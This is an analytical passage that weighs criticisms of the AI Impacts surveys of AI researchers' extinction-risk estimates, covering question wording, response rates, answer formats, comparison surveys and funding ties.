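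Grace and colleagues also cite an analysis of 199 surveys of all kinds, in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for lists of over 20,000 people was about 10%. By that standard, the 2023 survey's 15% response rate is respectable. The comparison is less favorable to the 2022 survey, because its list was about a fifth as long and shorter lists tend to get higher response rates.

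Newer data from AI Impacts would help, but its 2024 survey results still appear to be unpublished. AlexChalk (2025) asked for recent surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts again promised them soon in its October 2025 FAQ, the latest post listed on its blog.

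## Whether the questions or the funding tilted the result

A poor question can produce misleading answers even from a representative sample. Weiss-Blatt's third premise is that AI Impacts worded its two extinction questions too vaguely. In Techdirt, she put "(?!)" after the words "disempowerment of the human species" and complained that the questions had no time limit.

### No definition and no date

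Vague wording makes answers hard to interpret, but it inflates a claim only if respondents were counting a wider range of outcomes than the one people later quote. The word "disempowerment" allows for that, because a respondent could count a world in which machines make every important decision while people live on in comfort, which is not extinction.

Grace accepts much of this. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she explains that the team wanted to include any outcome that effectively ends humanity, even if some people survive. She sees some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the answers, because some respondents wrote in other risks and AI researchers often seem more concerned about other issues. She also warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction," as Harris and Tegmark did, can mislead. If someone answered exactly 10% and counted any outcome besides extinction,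 their estimate for extinction alone would be below the 10% in the popular claim.

The missing date can matter just as much. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist and a research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, described a project that brought together people who worry about AI risk and people who doubt it. The two groups disagreed strongly about the risk by 2100. But over the next 1,000 years, the worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. Those outcomes included extinction and the loss of at least half the population. If a question gives no end date, even someone sceptical about the risk this century could answer 10% or more.

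In 2023, AI Impacts added a version of the general extinction question with a 100-year limit, and the results suggest that a time limit makes only a modest difference. Grace points out that the median was 5% with or without the limit, and that the share of respondents who answered 10% or more was 41% with it and 47% without. The effect is probably small because researchers expect the technology fairly soon. According to AI Impacts, their combined forecast in 2022 was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2059, so a 100-year limit still covers most of the danger. The team did not try a time limit on the loss-of-control question, which is the source of the popular figure.

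### Two medians in the wrong order

In 2022 the median answer was 10% to the loss-of-control question but only 5% to the general extinction question. Yet extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall, which also includes other causes, such as a group deliberately using AI to build a devastating weapon.

AI Impacts' first explanation for the doubling is chance. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more respondents answer 10% instead of 5%. This makes the doubling look more dramatic than it is. The medians were again 5% and 10% in 2023, but the shares of respondents who answered 10% or more were close, at 47% and 51%. The margin of error for that difference is 1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53/1321 + 0.51 × 0.49/661), or about 4.7 percentage points, so the four-point gap could still be chance. For the much smaller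 groups of 2022, the margin is about 11 points.

Chance is less convincing as a full explanation because the answers came out in the wrong order both times. The team's other explanation is the representativeness heuristic. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people who read a description of a politically active woman called Linda thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Machines escaping human control make a similarly vivid story, whereas people who got the general question had to imagine for themselves how disaster might happen.

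Another, simpler explanation may be that hurried respondents took the loss-of-control question to mean "if humans cannot control AI, how likely is extinction?" They would then give higher estimates without making any error of reasoning.

Weiss-Blatt's article doesn't mention the contradiction, although it would have helped her case. If the vivid story or a misreading pushed answers up, the 10% median behind the popular claim is too high. Respondents may also not have thought of loss of control when they answered the general question, in which case the 5% is too low. AI Impacts could find out more by asking the same people both questions.

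### Assumed machines and missing mechanisms

Two researchers objected in Scientific American to the wording of the survey's 2023 round. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to take part, pointed out that some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, which not every researcher expects. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could support alarming conclusions.

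He is right about the outcome question. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does. The researcher's overall estimate is then 5%, but the survey records 10%. Such doubts are common. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether artificial general intelligence, a similar but looser idea, is inevitable, 24% of researchers disagreed and 25% took neither side.

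But the assumption appears in neither explicit extinction question, so it can't explain the 10% median. If it had a large effect, the outcome question should have drawn the highest answers, but in 2023 it drew the lowest. This comparison is imperfect because respondents to that question also had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have lowered the probability they gave the worst one.

Tim van Erven, who took part in the survey and regretted it, complained of "baseless speculation about human extinction" with no mechanism, no clear account of what the AI could do and no date. His complaint fits the general extinction question well, but the loss-of-control question includes a broad mechanism, and the people who got it gave slightly higher probabilities. Adding a mechanism seems unlikely to lower the numbers.

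The order of the questions could also have influenced the answers. The 2022 questionnaire included an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable AI might pursue its goals in ways that harm us. Anyone who read it just before estimating the risk of extinction might have given a higher number. The published list of questions does not preserve their order, so readers cannot use it to check whether this happened. For 2023, Grace says that half the respondents answered a question about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. Comparing the two halves would show whether the order mattered.

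More broadly, Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully before they answer. Grace largely agrees, and calls the forecasts rough estimates that nobody should treat as highly reliable. She defends asking for them because policy always depends on guesses about the future, and because people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The survey is much better evidence against that old belief than for a 10% risk, but Harris uses it as evidence of the risk in the airplane analogy.

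### Percentages and odds

The most serious evidence against the numbers comes from an experiment with the public. Karger and colleagues (2023) asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The team then showed the same group the odds of various events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked for new estimates in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI. The estimate for AI had dropped by a factor of 600,000.

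If AI researchers reacted even roughly like this, changing the answer format would leave hardly any of them at 10%. Grace replies that people who really mean one in a million but feel they must give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and would have no reason to write 5%. She also asks what answers of 10% or 50% could mean if 5% is a clumsy way of writing a tiny number. She adds that, to her knowledge, nobody had repeated the finding, and that it is unclear whether the lower answers are more accurate. She would expect people to lower their estimates as they thought more about the subject, but respondents who have thought about it a lot give similar or somewhat higher numbers.

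Her first reply is weaker than it looks, because the graduates gave a median of 5% for extinction from any cause before dropping to 1 in 15 million. Karger also cites Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a New York Times podcast asked her how likely AI is to cause human extinction, she called herself an optimist and, in his paraphrase, suggested "maybe like 15%". People evidently use fairly large percentages for risks they regard as small.

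Grace has a stronger case for doubting the lower answers, and a follow-up by Karger's team supports her. When the team removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest odds that remained. They may have had no number in mind and just meant "as unlikely as possible". If so, the examples had lowered their answers, much as a scale from 0% to 100% may raise answers.

Examples can also make people more accurate. Karger asked his interviewer for the odds that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she first guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the odds for lightning, she said 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Human extinction has no known rate to compare estimates with, so nobody can say which format brings people nearer the truth. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Karger, his team had not yet tried the method on experts. AI researchers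 work with probabilities and may be harder to sway, but even a tenfold drop would turn an answer of 10% into 1%.

### A probability and a main worry

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London reject asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, hides their uncertainty and keeps them from describing risk in their own terms. In their own 2024 survey, they instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk.

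The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Karanam, the team's main coder, acknowledges in the article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this took subjective judgment. The table lists the four most common worries and five that are close in subject to the extinction questions.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
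|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

AI Impacts' questions covered disempowerment and loss of control as well as extinction. The three categories that match those questions add up to 8.4%, and all five add up to 12%. Both sums are upper limits, because one answer can count in several categories. Still, the figure for existential risk is low partly because the team divided the answers so finely. Karanam writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

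The result does not contradict AI Impacts' survey, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance at some point in the future and still worry most about fake videos, which already exist. Similarly, only 4.5% of the answers named bias, but that doesn't mean the other researchers think AI is free of it.

AI Impacts found the same pattern in its own 2022 survey. After reading Russell's argument, 58% of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. Only 27% thought working on it was more valuable at the time than working on other AI problems, and 40% thought it was less valuable.

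The London team also found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits were at least as great as its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. This is harder to reconcile with a literal 10%, because if half of them expected a one-in-ten chance of extinction, more of them should have put the risks first. Perhaps they expect enormous benefits, or do not take their own percentages very literally.

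The full data from AI Impacts show plenty of disagreement, with answers ranging from zero to 50% and above. Quoting only "half" and "10%" hides that uncertainty. The London team's question is also limited, because it shows what researchers put first but not how seriously they take everything else.

A third kind of question gives another impression. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The sample was small and included safety researchers from a fellowship that Field belonged to. A campaigner could quote the 77%, and a sceptic the 43% or London's 3%, and both would be quoting accurately.

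### The funders and the team

Weiss-Blatt's fourth premise is that the people behind the survey had an interest in alarming results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is AI Impacts' fiscal sponsor, so it receives and manages money for the project. Weiss-Blatt lists further support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Effective Altruism Funds. Earlier money came from the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark, who spread the claim in Time, co-founded the latter. Her list also includes Fathom Radiant, which builds hardware for very large neural networks and has no obvious reason to want people to fear them.

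She focuses particularly on the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. In June 2022 it pledged up to $250,000 to rerun the 2016 survey. AI Impacts first thanked the fund for its money, then issued a correction saying the money never came because FTX had gone bankrupt. The correction does not fully answer the charge of bias, because FTX collapsed in November, three months after the team published its results, so the team expected the money while it was doing the work. The fraud at FTX, however, is irrelevant to how researchers answered the questionnaire.

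The team's backgrounds show ties similar to those in its funding. Grace had worked with MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and her colleague Ben Weinstein-Raun had spent years at MIRI. A third member, Zach Stein-Perlman, described himself as an "aspiring rationalist and effective altruist". On the results page, the team thanks many people for help or encouragement, including Nick Beckstead, who headed the Future Fund at the time.

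In the Techdirt article *2023*, a review of that year's "AI panic", Weiss-Blatt wrote that effective altruists had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014. That spending helps explain why the subject became so prominent, but the total does not show how much AI Impacts received or whether or how the money affected the survey.

### From interest to error

Weiss-Blatt shows convincingly that the team and its funders both believed AI is dangerous. To establish that this belief biased the result, she would need to show where it changed the survey, whether in the wording, the choice of people to invite or the treatment of their answers.

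The outcome question does little to support her suspicion. Grace's team had already used it in 2016, before the Future Fund existed, and published that survey in a peer-reviewed journal. Her suspicion fits the two explicit extinction questions better, since the team added them in 2022, when it was expecting FTX's money. But beside the 10% median, the team pointed out that the answer to that question could not logically be higher than the answer to the general one. A team trying to alarm the public would have had good reason to leave that out.

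A group led by Baobao Zhang asked AI researchers a similar question in 2019 and got a median of 2%, compared with AI Impacts' 5%. The difference could mean that AI Impacts' wording produces higher numbers, but Zhang's group had changed several definitions, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

AI Impacts also published the anonymized answers, which Weiss-Blatt used to show how few people had answered the extinction questions. Her article reports no miscalculated or altered figure. That is decent evidence against crude manipulation, but it can't rule out subtler bias, because the data don't show how people would have answered a different question. In December 2024, AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 round with open-source code.

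Grace says she has little incentive to please funders because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. This is not very reassuring, since the money may be easy to find because funders like such work. Her better point is that much of the money raised for the survey went to respondents, to persuade people with no interest in the subject to take part. She argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias to please the donors. That is a good answer to concerns about who took the survey, but it doesn't address how the questions were worded.

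Belief is a more likely source of bias than money. People who think AI may destroy humanity will ask about it, and they may not notice when their wording favors their view. Grace told Scientific American that she had written "one of the best pieces on the counterarguments" to the case for extinction, and that her colleagues' views vary more than people think. Her essay shows she knows the other side's arguments, which should help her write fair questions but doesn't guarantee that she will.

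Weiss-Blatt's comparison with Robert F. Kennedy Jr. goes too far. Scientists reject Kennedy's claims about vaccines because a large body of medical evidence contradicts them, not because of his motives. AI Impacts was also studying other people's opinions, not the danger itself. An opponent of vaccines could run a fair poll of doctors, and readers would judge it by its sample and questions.

Weiss-Blatt has a point of view as well. Freethink's contributor page, *Nirit Weiss-Blatt*, lists her as a former research fellow at the University of Southern California and names no funder. She writes AI Panic, and her reputation depends partly on the idea that people exaggerate the dangers of AI, so her figures need checking too. The counts of answers in her article are correct.
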